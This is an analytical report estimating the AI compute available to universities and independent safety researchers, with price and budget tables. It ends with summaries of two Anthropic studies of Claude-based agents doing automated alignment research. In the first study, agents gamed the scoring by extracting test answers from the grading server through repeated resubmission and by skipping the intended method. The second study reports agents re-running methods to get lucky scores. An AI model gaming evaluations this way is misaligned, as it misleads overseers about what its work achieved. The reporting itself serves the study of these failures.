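Universities' AI compute can be measured with an inventory, which counts the chips in campus machines, or a survey, which asks researchers how many chips they can use. The two results are hard to convert into each other because researchers share chips. According to Stanford University's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*, the university's 248 H100s serve more than 190 research groups. That is about 1.3 chips per group, but a group may run a job on dozens of chips and then wait while others use them. If 190 groups each reported that they could use eight chips, the survey total would be 1,520, about six times the actual number.

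Access rules also make survey answers ambiguous. At the University of Florida, a group gets priority on as many GPUs as it pays for, and can use nine times as many at low priority when they are idle. A group that has paid for four could truthfully answer "four" or "36".

Inventories, by contrast, miss chips that researchers use. A university's list rarely includes a server under a desk in one laboratory, or cloud time that a researcher charges to a grant or a personal card. Inventories also count every chip in full, even if chemists and astronomers use it most of the time.

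### The inventory of US campuses

In June 2025 Shu and colleagues surveyed large computers at about 50 leading US research institutions, relying mainly on published specifications. They included a machine if it had at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion operations per second. They left out smaller clusters and cloud credits, which many AI researchers depend on. They compared growth in three sectors from 2020 to 2025:

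| Sector | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 18% | 2.3-fold |
| US national laboratories | 43% | 6-fold |
| Industry | 78% | 18-fold |

The order of the three is believable, but the rates are rough. The survey doesn't explain how it calculated them. Its own figures for the fastest laboratory machine (0.20 quintillion operations per second in 2020 and 1.74 quintillion in 2024) imply growth of 72% a year, not 43%. Industry's 78% also looks low, since worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing about 150% a year.

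Spending data fit the slow growth of compute at universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that median research spending at US computing departments with PhD programmes rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or 8% a year before inflation. Chips also became cheaper per operation, so that budget could plausibly have bought 18% more compute each year.

The survey's total for campus machines, about 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second), is less useful. Six machines that the survey names add up to 47–49 petaflops, so the total probably covers only those six. It leaves out Frontera in Texas, which the survey rates at 23.5 petaflops, and includes Stampede 2, which supplies a fifth of the total and runs on ordinary processors.

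Another figure in the survey is probably too high. The survey lists "tens of thousands" of modern GPUs at a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, shared by Harvard, MIT and four other universities. Florida's 1,120 A100s reach 17.2 petaflops, so 20,000 A100s would reach about 307 petaflops, six times the survey's total for all campuses. Many of the Holyoke devices may be small graphics cards, or the count may be wrong.

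### Empire AI

Some universities now buy chips together. Empire AI is a $500 million consortium of New York universities, the state government and private donors, with its computers at the University at Buffalo. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lists 144 H100s and 48 H200s in the first system, Alpha, and 288 B200s in the second, Beta. Alpha counts as 192 H100e. Beta's chips sit in GB200 racks, so each counts as 2.53 H100e, for a total of 729.

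UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reported that Beta cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. That is $139,000 per GPU, because the price includes storage, networking and other equipment. UBNow also reported that Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity. But measured in H100e, Beta has seven times the compute Alpha started with (104 H100s) and less than four times what Alpha has now.

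Empire AI measures time in service units. An hour on one Alpha GPU costs one unit, and an hour on one Beta GPU costs two. This allows a check on the chip counts:

**(192 × 1 + 288 × 2) × 8,760 hours ≈ 6.7 million units a year**

Columbia puts the yearly supply at 6.3 million units, or 94% of what the chips could deliver, which is about right for machines that need some maintenance. If the supply had been twice what the chips could deliver, one of the figures would have been wrong.

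Each project also gets only a small share of the machine. A new project at Columbia can request up to 2,000 units at first. Beta accepts only jobs that use at least four GPUs, so 2,000 units last at most 250 hours, or about ten days. At $0.50 per unit, half of which Columbia pays, the allocation costs the researcher $500. Almost any grant would cover that, so the limit is the supply of chips. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* tells unsuccessful applicants that there were "many more proposals than the system can support" and mentions long waits.

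The consortium's third system, Gamma, will be much larger. Buffalo Rising's *Gilbane Invites Local Contractors to Empire AI Opportunities & Awareness Session* (2026) gives its design limit as 15 MW of computing power. That would run about 18,000 H100e using GB200s, or more with newer chips. The builders aim to finish most of the work in late 2027. UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) reports that the centre is expected to be operating in late summer 2028, so Gamma adds nothing to the total before then.

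### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot mostly gives researchers time on existing computers, so an inventory that counts both NAIRR and those computers includes the same hardware twice.

*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the pilot's first machines could together perform 3.77 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. CSET equated this with about 5,000 H100s, which matches the rating of the slower plug-in version of the chip. The machines equal about 3,800 standard H100s, which are rated at 990 trillion operations per second each. One old supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the compute, and its operator planned to retire it in October 2024. The other machines equal about 480 standard H100s.

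Researchers received far less compute than these machines could deliver. CSET calculated that the time the pilot had granted to AI projects amounted to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That equals about 900,000 hours on one H100 at full speed, or roughly 100 H100s running for a year. CSET left out some hours that the pilot had not yet assigned to a machine, but these are too few to explain the difference. Estimates of what academics can use should therefore start from granted hours where these are published.

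Company donations can provide as much compute as the public machines. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, equal to running 114 H100s for a year. That is more compute than all the grants CSET counted on the federal machines. If the pilot's roughly 900 teams shared the donation equally, each could run four H100s for less than 12 days.

By 2026 the NAIRR Pilot offered 400 A100s and 400 older A40s on the Delta computer in Illinois, 64 A100s at Purdue University and 48 on Lonestar6 in Texas. Together these are equal to about 220 H100e. Lonestar6 has more than 250 GPUs, so most of them are reserved for other users. Microsoft and IBM were still offering cloud time, but Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their offers.

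In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the centre's tasks as coordination, a shared website, training and user support. Converting the $35 million into a number of GPUs would be a mistake, because these tasks don't include buying chips.

### Other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thin, and few of the available sources count AI chips. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 academic clusters but groups most of them by number of ordinary processor cores. Fifteen clusters consist only of GPU machines. Ten clusters serve only particular research groups, and 12 require a peer-reviewed proposal for access. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that the country's research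 institutions rely mainly on A100s and still run the older V100s.

Canada publishes the most useful data, because its universities share a national platform. For 2025–26, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to award, or roughly 1,600 H100s at about 12 units per H100. Applicants received 31% of the GPU time they asked for, compared with 84% of the ordinary computing time.

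There is no comparable figure for universities in China, India, Africa or Latin America. The missing figure for China matters most for a world total, because Chinese universities publish a lot of AI research and could own many chips that none of these sources count.

### An order-of-magnitude total

A rough total can start with US machines whose chips are known. It should include Delta, Vista and similar machines because universities run them and the government total excludes them, even though they serve researchers nationwide.

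| Machine | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | 288 B200 | 730 |
| Vista, University of Texas | 600 GH200 | 600 |
| HiPerGator-AI, University of Florida | 1,120 A100 | 350 |
| Princeton University | 300 H100 | 300 |
| Torch, New York University | about 270 H200 | 270 |
| Marlowe, Stanford University | 248 H100 | 250 |
| Empire AI Alpha | 144 H100, 48 H200 | 190 |
| Delta, University of Illinois | 400 A100, 400 A40 | 190 |
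| Lonestar6, University of Texas | about 250 A100 | 80 |
| University at Albany | 192 GPUs | 60 |
| Anvil, Purdue University | 64 A100 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **about 3,000** |

The Princeton count comes from Princeton Alumni Weekly, and the Albany count from HPCwire's *UAlbany Unveils $16.5M AI Supercomputer to Boost Research Across SUNY*. The table counts Albany's GPUs as A100s. If they are H100s, the total rises by about 130. The number for Torch is an estimate based on its benchmark score of 10.8 petaflops and the ratio of chips to petaflops for Britain's Isambard-AI, which scores 216.5 petaflops with 5,448 similar chips.

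The table leaves out two large projects because it is unclear whether they are running. Texas A&M University planned to buy 760 Hopper GPUs, which would make its system slightly larger than Empire AI Beta. The Horizon computer, which NSF planned to open in Texas in 2026, would perform more than 4 quintillion AI operations per second. That is at least 2,000 H100e if those are 8-bit operations and 4,000 if they are 16-bit, so Horizon could more than double the total.

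The rest of the estimate depends on guesses. Allen and Taufer count 146 US universities in R1, the top category for research activity, and about 135 of them have no machine in the table.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machines in the table | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| H100e at each of 135 other universities (guess) | 25 | 75 | 200 |
| H100e at all 135 | 3,400 | 10,100 | 27,000 |
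| **US total** | **6,400** | **13,100** | **30,000** |
| Other countries, as a multiple of the US (guess) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **World total** | **about 10,000** | **about 33,000** | **about 90,000** |

The central estimate is that universities hold 0.1% of the 33 million H100e running worldwide in October 2026, with a range of 0.03–0.3%. This is about a fifth of the total for government machines. The low and high columns are not a 90% interval, since nobody has measured how accurate guesses like these are.

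We can check the guess of 75 H100e against university budgets. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $1.9 million. According to Allen and Taufer, the median R1 university spends $6.1 million a year on computing research in states that receive special federal support because they win little research funding, and $14.9 million in other states. If the chips last four years, they would take about 8% of the smaller budget and 3% of the larger one. The high guess of 200 would take about 20% and 8%, which is hard to believe for a typical university.

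Canada provides another check. The United States has about eight times Canada's population, so at the same compute per person it would have around 13,000 H100e. That is close to the central estimate, but partly by luck, because the Canadian figure excludes machines that individual universities own.

The government total includes Alps and Isambard-AI, which together have 16,300 H100e and could reasonably be counted as academic instead. Moving them would raise the academic total by half.

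Counting borrowed chips could change the university total even more. Shu and colleagues describe an Amazon research cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips that university laboratories can apply to use. If all of them were Trainium2s, they would equal 26,000 H100e, twice the central estimate for US universities. Amazon owns the cluster, so it would count only toward a total of the compute universities use, and only for the hours they receive.

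### What researchers said they could use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of academic GPU access, which dates from April 2024. The survey circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions around the world replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions covered what one person or project could use, not what a whole laboratory owned.

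The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines.

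"Four GPUs" can mean very different amounts of compute. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, worth about 0.3 H100e at 16 bits. Four A100s are worth 1.3 H100e, and four H100s are worth 4. Multiplying the number of researchers by four H100s would give far too high an estimate, since nine in ten respondents had no H100s.

With 50 replies, even a random sample would leave the 85% figure uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and people unhappy with their computers may have been more likely to answer. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

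CSET's survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), is larger but older. It ran in spring and summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers collected addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and had worked at US institutions, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if everyone on the list was invited. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

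The two surveys allow a rough test of the US total. If all 27,172 authors each ran four A100s at the same time, they would use about 34,000 H100e. The central estimate of 13,100 would let each author run four A100s 38% of the time, which is consistent with researchers getting GPUs for days and then waiting. An estimate that allowed only 2% of the time would have been hard to reconcile with the survey. The test is rough because some of the authors work in industry and many new researchers have joined the field since 2021.

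There appears to be no newer survey of the same kind. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still cited the four-GPU figure from 2024. Recent work takes GPU counts from published papers instead. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing, but only 38.5% gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs, and another 11% gave only the model. The study counts each paper in this second group as using one GPU, so it could record a project that used 64 GPUs as using one.

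### Is the shortage of chips or of people?

Some university leaders say a lack of chips shuts their institutions out of AI research. In late 2024, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said all US universities combined "could not build a version of ChatGPT right now". Kantrowitz, in *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*, contrasted Stanford's roughly 300 GPUs with the 1.8 million Microsoft was aiming for.

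The claim about ChatGPT no longer holds for raw compute. CSET considered 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At 25% of peak speed, the 3,000 H100e in the table could do that in about seven weeks. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take them more than four years. The larger obstacle is that the machines are on different campuses and hundreds of projects share them.

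CSET concluded instead that a lack of talent holds researchers back more than a lack of compute. In its survey, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first spend the money on hiring people and about a fifth would first spend it on compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers, and 43% of all respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

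These answers are weaker evidence against a shortage than they appear. Researchers tend to think of projects that fit the machines they have, so a project that needs 1,000 GPUs may never get far enough for anyone to reject it. An hour on an old desktop GPU also counted the same as an hour on an A100. Even in 2022, 76% had revised projects at least sometimes because they lacked compute, and the heaviest users worried most about future access.

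The Canadian allocations are better evidence of a shortage because they are recent and record what researchers received. Applicants may ask for more than they need when they expect a cut, but they would have the same reason to inflate requests for ordinary processors, and those requests were mostly met. The shortage is also uneven. R1 universities supplied about 71% of the users of US national research computers from 2014 to 2023, according to Allen and Taufer.

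But more chips don't guarantee better research, as the title of the 2026 study of language-processing papers states. Skill can also replace some hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of a one-billion-parameter model on four A100s and estimated that a full run would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 with carefully chosen ones.

CSET's ranking of talent above compute probably doesn't apply to research done by AI agents. It treats people and chips as separate purchases, but agents need chips to do their work. Some of the 52% who wanted to hire researchers or programmers could now buy agent time instead, which would turn part of the reported talent shortage into a compute shortage. A group with only four GPUs would have to divide them between the agents and their experiments, or pay a company to run the agents.

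The finding could still hold for the people who choose the questions and check the results. If one professor can review the work of only three agents, chips for 30 more would add little. How many agents a professor can review depends on how reliable the agents are, which respondents in 2022 could not judge. Repeating the survey with "agent time" as a separate option for spending a doubled budget would show how much researchers' priorities have changed.

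## Counting what independent safety researchers can rent or are given

Independent safety organisations own almost no AI chips. They mostly rent them or pay a developer to run its models, so the hardware appears in ownership data under other companies' names. Any chips they did buy would fall within the 3.2 million H100e that Epoch AI leaves unassigned. A cluster of 100 H100s would be 0.0005% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, far smaller than the error in any large owner's figure. Government safety institutes are also missing from the data, because they rent chips or use national machines that the government total already includes.

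Grants and budgets are easier to find than chips, so the estimate has to start from money.

### From a budget to chips

The conversion is:

**H100s running all year = budget × share spent on compute ÷ (price per H100-hour × 8,760)**

At $2.50 an hour, $1 million spent entirely on compute buys 400,000 H100-hours, or about 46 H100s for a year. Most small buyers now have to pay more than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 for 28 November. Amazon charges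 much more. IntuitionLabs, a company blog, lists Amazon's October prices as $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand.

| Price per H100-hour | What it measures | Hours for $1 million | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | one-year contract, October 2025 | 588,000 | 67 |
| $2.35 | one-year contract, March 2026 | 426,000 | 49 |
| $2.74 | completed rentals, October 2026 | 365,000 | 42 |
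| $2.95 | implied rental price, November 2026 | 339,000 | 39 |
| $3.53 | median advertised price, October 2026 | 283,000 | 32 |
| $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid, October 2026 | 168,000 | 19 |
| $6.88 | Amazon, on demand, October 2026 | 145,000 | 17 |

$1 million buys four times as many hours at the price in the top row as at the price in the bottom row, so an estimate should state which price it uses and the date of that price. Prices also change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 rental price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September.

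Some indexes don't show such price changes. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a composite H100 price of $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, although one-year contracts became 38% more expensive over that period. SemiAnalysis warns that cloud companies often change their posted prices only after the contract market has moved.

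A one-year contract has a lower hourly price than on-demand rental, but the customer also pays for idle hours. In April 2026 these contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 per chip-hour, with a midpoint of $2.40. At that midpoint, a contract is cheaper than the later advertised on-demand price of $3.53 only if the chips are busy more than 68% of the time. A small group that runs a few large experiments and then spends weeks analysing them may not use the chips that much.

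A group renting newer B200 chips currently gets about 30% less rated compute per dollar than one renting H100s. A B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, or $4.14 per H100e-hour.

The number of GPUs a non-profit can rent depends as much on the share of its budget spent on compute as on the price. A non-profit that spends a fifth of its $10 million annual budget on compute can rent 77 H100s year-round at $2.95 an hour, compared with 387 if the whole budget went on compute. Audited accounts with a line for cloud services would show the actual share, and the number of research staff gives a rough check, since salaries are usually funded first.

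### Money promised, money spent and hours used

The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has published more figures than most funders. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million in backing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also offered "up to £5 million" in Amazon cloud credits. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that by February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme had by then chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes more than £27 million as awarded.

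All of these figures are promises or awards. The money spent would be lower until the projects end, and only part of it would go on chips. Researchers may also use fewer chip-hours than they pay for or are given, if they let credits expire or leave rented chips idle.

The estimate for the Amazon credits depends heavily on which price is used. The offer was for up to £5 million, or about $6.7 million at the late October 2026 exchange rate. That would buy at most 975,000 H100-hours at Amazon's on-demand price, enough to run 111 H100s for a year. The general market price of $2.95 per hour would give 2.3 million hours, but the credits can't be spent at cheaper cloud companies.

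The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months. Spread over 15 months, the middle of that range, the £27 million in grants comes to about £22 million a year, or $29 million. The share for compute is a guess, because the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* leaves the mix of cash and credits to be set case by case. It is probably modest, since the projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics, such as a study by economists at Yale and MIT of the incentives and information that shape an AI system's behaviour. If compute were a quarter of the total, it would come to about $7 million a year.

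Rising prices have reduced what that money buys. Applicants drew up their first budgets in 2025, when one-year contracts were near their lowest price. A project that budgeted at $1.70 an hour and signed at $2.40 in April 2026 got 29% fewer hours than planned.

The £27 million may not recur. In February 2026 AISI said applications for another round would open that summer, but it now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Unless a new round follows, this source will gradually run out as the projects finish.

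### Other sources of compute

AISI also needs compute for its own research. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised it an extra £120 million ($161 million). If that covers three years and a fifth goes on compute, both of which are guesses, AISI would have about $11 million a year for compute on top of its existing budget.

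Part of a government institute's compute may never appear in its accounts. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards to British start-ups of up to 1 million GPU-hours on the national supercomputer in Bristol. The maximum award equals 114 chips running for a year, worth nearly $3 million at the November price for H100s. An institute with a similar award would pay no rent for the chips, but the hours should still count towards its research capacity.

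*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The total is probably much higher now. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety grants, and other foundations have their own programmes. These grants pay for salaries as well as chips. If philanthropic funders together spend $75 million a year on technical safety research, and a fifth of that pays for compute, the compute budget is $15 million a year.

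In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, was running a shared cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers. Those chips are equivalent to 81 H100e, which would cost about $2 million a year to rent at current prices. A shared cluster can easily be counted twice, once as chips and again as the grant that paid for them.

Developers also give compute away. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 each in credits for its models, about what it costs to rent one H100 for two weeks. In 2025 Anthropic advertised much more, around $15,000 a month in compute for each of its safety fellows. If there were 50 fellows, which is a guess, they would receive $9 million a year. Anthropic's researchers also mentor the fellows, so an estimator could reasonably count that money under companies instead.

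A researcher given $1,000 of credits for a company's models gets the use of less than $1,000 worth of hardware, because the price of a model's output includes the developer's profit and some of the cost of creating the model.

Larger offers exist outside alignment. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources to a new British biosecurity laboratory. That is over seven times the size of the Alignment Project, so it would make up most of any alignment research total that included it.

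### A rough total

The table gives annual compute in millions of dollars. It leaves out the general academic schemes, such as NAIRR, because they are open to every field.

| Source | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 2 | 7 | 14 | published awards, guessed compute share |
| Philanthropic grants | 2 | 15 | 60 | mostly a guess |
| Shared clusters | 0 | 2 | 4 | one chip count from 2023 |
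| Developers' credits and fellowships | 2 | 10 | 30 | guess |
| **Total for outside researchers** | **6** | **34** | **108** | |
| **H100s for a year, at $2.95** | **230** | **1,300** | **4,200** | |
| AISI's own compute, counted under governments | 4 | 11 | 32 | published increase, guessed period and share |

For the Alignment Project, the low case assumes the awards are spread over two years and 10% goes to compute, while the high case assumes they all fall in one year and 40% goes to compute. For philanthropy, the low case counts only Open Philanthropy's $12 million, with 15% for compute, and the high case counts $200 million from all funders, with 30% for compute. As with the university total, the low and high columns are not a 90% interval.

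The central estimate of 1,300 H100s is 0.004% of the compute running worldwide in October 2026. Even if the true figure is three times as high, independent researchers together have less compute than many individual neocloud customers.

We can check these totals by dividing them by the number of researchers. If 500 people do technical safety research outside companies and governments, which is also a guess, the central total works out to $68,000 of compute per person a year, or about 2.6 H100s. That is a bit over a third of what an Anthropic fellow gets, which seems reasonable for an average that includes people doing theory. The high total works out to $216,000 per person, more than a fellow gets, which is hard to believe unless the field is much larger than 500 people.

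The sources also overlap. OpenAI, AISI and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences all gave money to the Alignment Project. Each contribution should count once, under the programme that distributes it. Many recipients work at universities. The chips they rent are not in the inventory of campus machines, so no hardware appears twice, but a strict division by sector would move their share to the university column.

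### What each kind of access allows

Two groups with the same budget may be able to do very different research, depending on what they have access to.

| Kind of access | What a researcher can do | What the researcher can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Train, alter and take apart any model whose weights are public, and run experiments of any design | Study the internal workings of Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose weights are secret |
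| Paid access to a company's model | Test its behaviour, and use it as a research agent | Read its internal calculations or retrain it freely |
| Deeper access, by agreement | Test a model before its release, examine its weights or internal calculations, or use a version without the usual safeguards, depending on the agreement | Go beyond what the developer has agreed to |

Interpretability research usually requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. To find out whether a model represents a lie differently from an honest mistake, a researcher has to read its internal calculations while it answers. A researcher using rented chips has to do this with an open-weight model, which may lack the behaviour that makes the newest closed models worrying.

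Paid access suits different questions. A group can put a model in a simulated office, give it a reason to deceive its user and count how often it does so. It can also have the model write and run the experiments. The results depend on how much the group can spend. AISI has warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI was discussing cyberattacks, but the problem is similar for any behaviour that appears only in long tasks or after many attempts.

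Deeper access matters most for finding a problem before the public gets the model. AISI tests the most powerful models before their release and tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models. Most independent groups have no standing arrangement like this.

### When money can't buy access

In early 2026, a group with money could still fail to find chips to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the cloud companies it asked had sold out completely. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, which typically hold eight GPUs and suit a small research team.

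Providers that did have chips could demand better terms. SemiAnalysis assumes in its contract prices that the customer pays 25% in advance. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2.40 an hour each costs $1.35 million, so the advance payment is about $340,000, more than half the average Alignment Project grant. If the grant is paid in instalments, the first one might not cover the advance payment.

Safety researchers also compete for chips with the companies they study. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply and of a roughly 30% rise in GPU prices in the first months of 2026. The largest developers sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time, and renew their old contracts instead of letting the chips return to the market.

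Paid access to a model depends on the developer's terms of use. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends the same requests a criminal would, and an automatic filter may block both. The developer can limit how many requests a customer sends or close an account. It can also withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

Deeper access has no list price. The developer chooses who gets it, for how long, and often what they may publish. Funding can create a similar dependence. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* questions whether AISI's Alignment Project can be independent while relying so heavily on corporate partners. OpenAI has since provided about a fifth of the project's funding. That doesn't show that any funder has influenced a result, and the project has many other backers. But a group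 that publishes something embarrassing to a developer could lose access to its unreleased models, even if the group's budget stays the same.

An inventory of independent research capacity should therefore record more than a dollar figure for each organisation: the chip-hours it used, the money it spent on companies' models, and which models it could examine more deeply, with the dates and conditions of that access.

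## Converting compute into hours of automated alignment research

An agent needs compute for its own inference and for the experiments it starts, so the number of agents a fleet can support is:

**agents = compute available for alignment ÷ (inference per agent + experiments per agent)**

All three quantities on the right are in H100e. Multiplying the result by the hours the fleet runs gives agent-hours, so one agent running all year supplies 8,760 agent-hours.

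Experiments can easily take up most of the compute. Suppose an agent's own inference uses 0.2 H100e, a plausible figure for chips of the H100's generation. On a fleet of 1,000 H100e, the number of agents depends heavily on how many chips each one gets for experiments:

| Experiments per agent | Agents, at 0.2 H100e of inference each | Agents, if inference needed only half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 10,000 |
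| 1 H100e | 833 | 909 |
| 8 H100e | 122 | 123 |

Making inference twice as efficient doubles the number of agents that can run if they do no experiments, but adds about 1% if each agent also uses eight chips for experiments. An estimate that leaves out experiments can therefore be 40 times too high. Anthropic has published two studies of automated alignment research that show how much compute the experiments need.

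### Nine agents and one problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

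**PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)**

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had about half a billion. Both are tiny by current standards, and each training run took less than two hours.

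Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' work cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

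The agents cost about as much as the two researchers' time would have, and they closed four times as much of the gap. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers in its next study, that time would have cost $16,800, not counting compute.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents' method works, because they could submit answers for scoring on the test data as often as they liked. On other data, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

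The agents also engaged in reward hacking, finding ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted test answers from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

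The method they tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data and was not the method that reached 0.97. One attempt is little evidence of what agents could find by working on large models directly, but it does show that results from small experiments may not carry over.

### Ten alignment failures

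*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider set of problems, ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

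Each attempt followed the same steps:

1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A separate model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200.
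5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checked its general abilities.

The score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The share of the gap closed by their best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, and averaged 59% across the ten failures.

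The gains mostly held up in other tests. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always improved behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages difficult conversations with another and a judge model rates the replies.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours for a team of five. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards.

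The check on general abilities was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failed methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check because the test samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Cheating was less of a problem than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because agents re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

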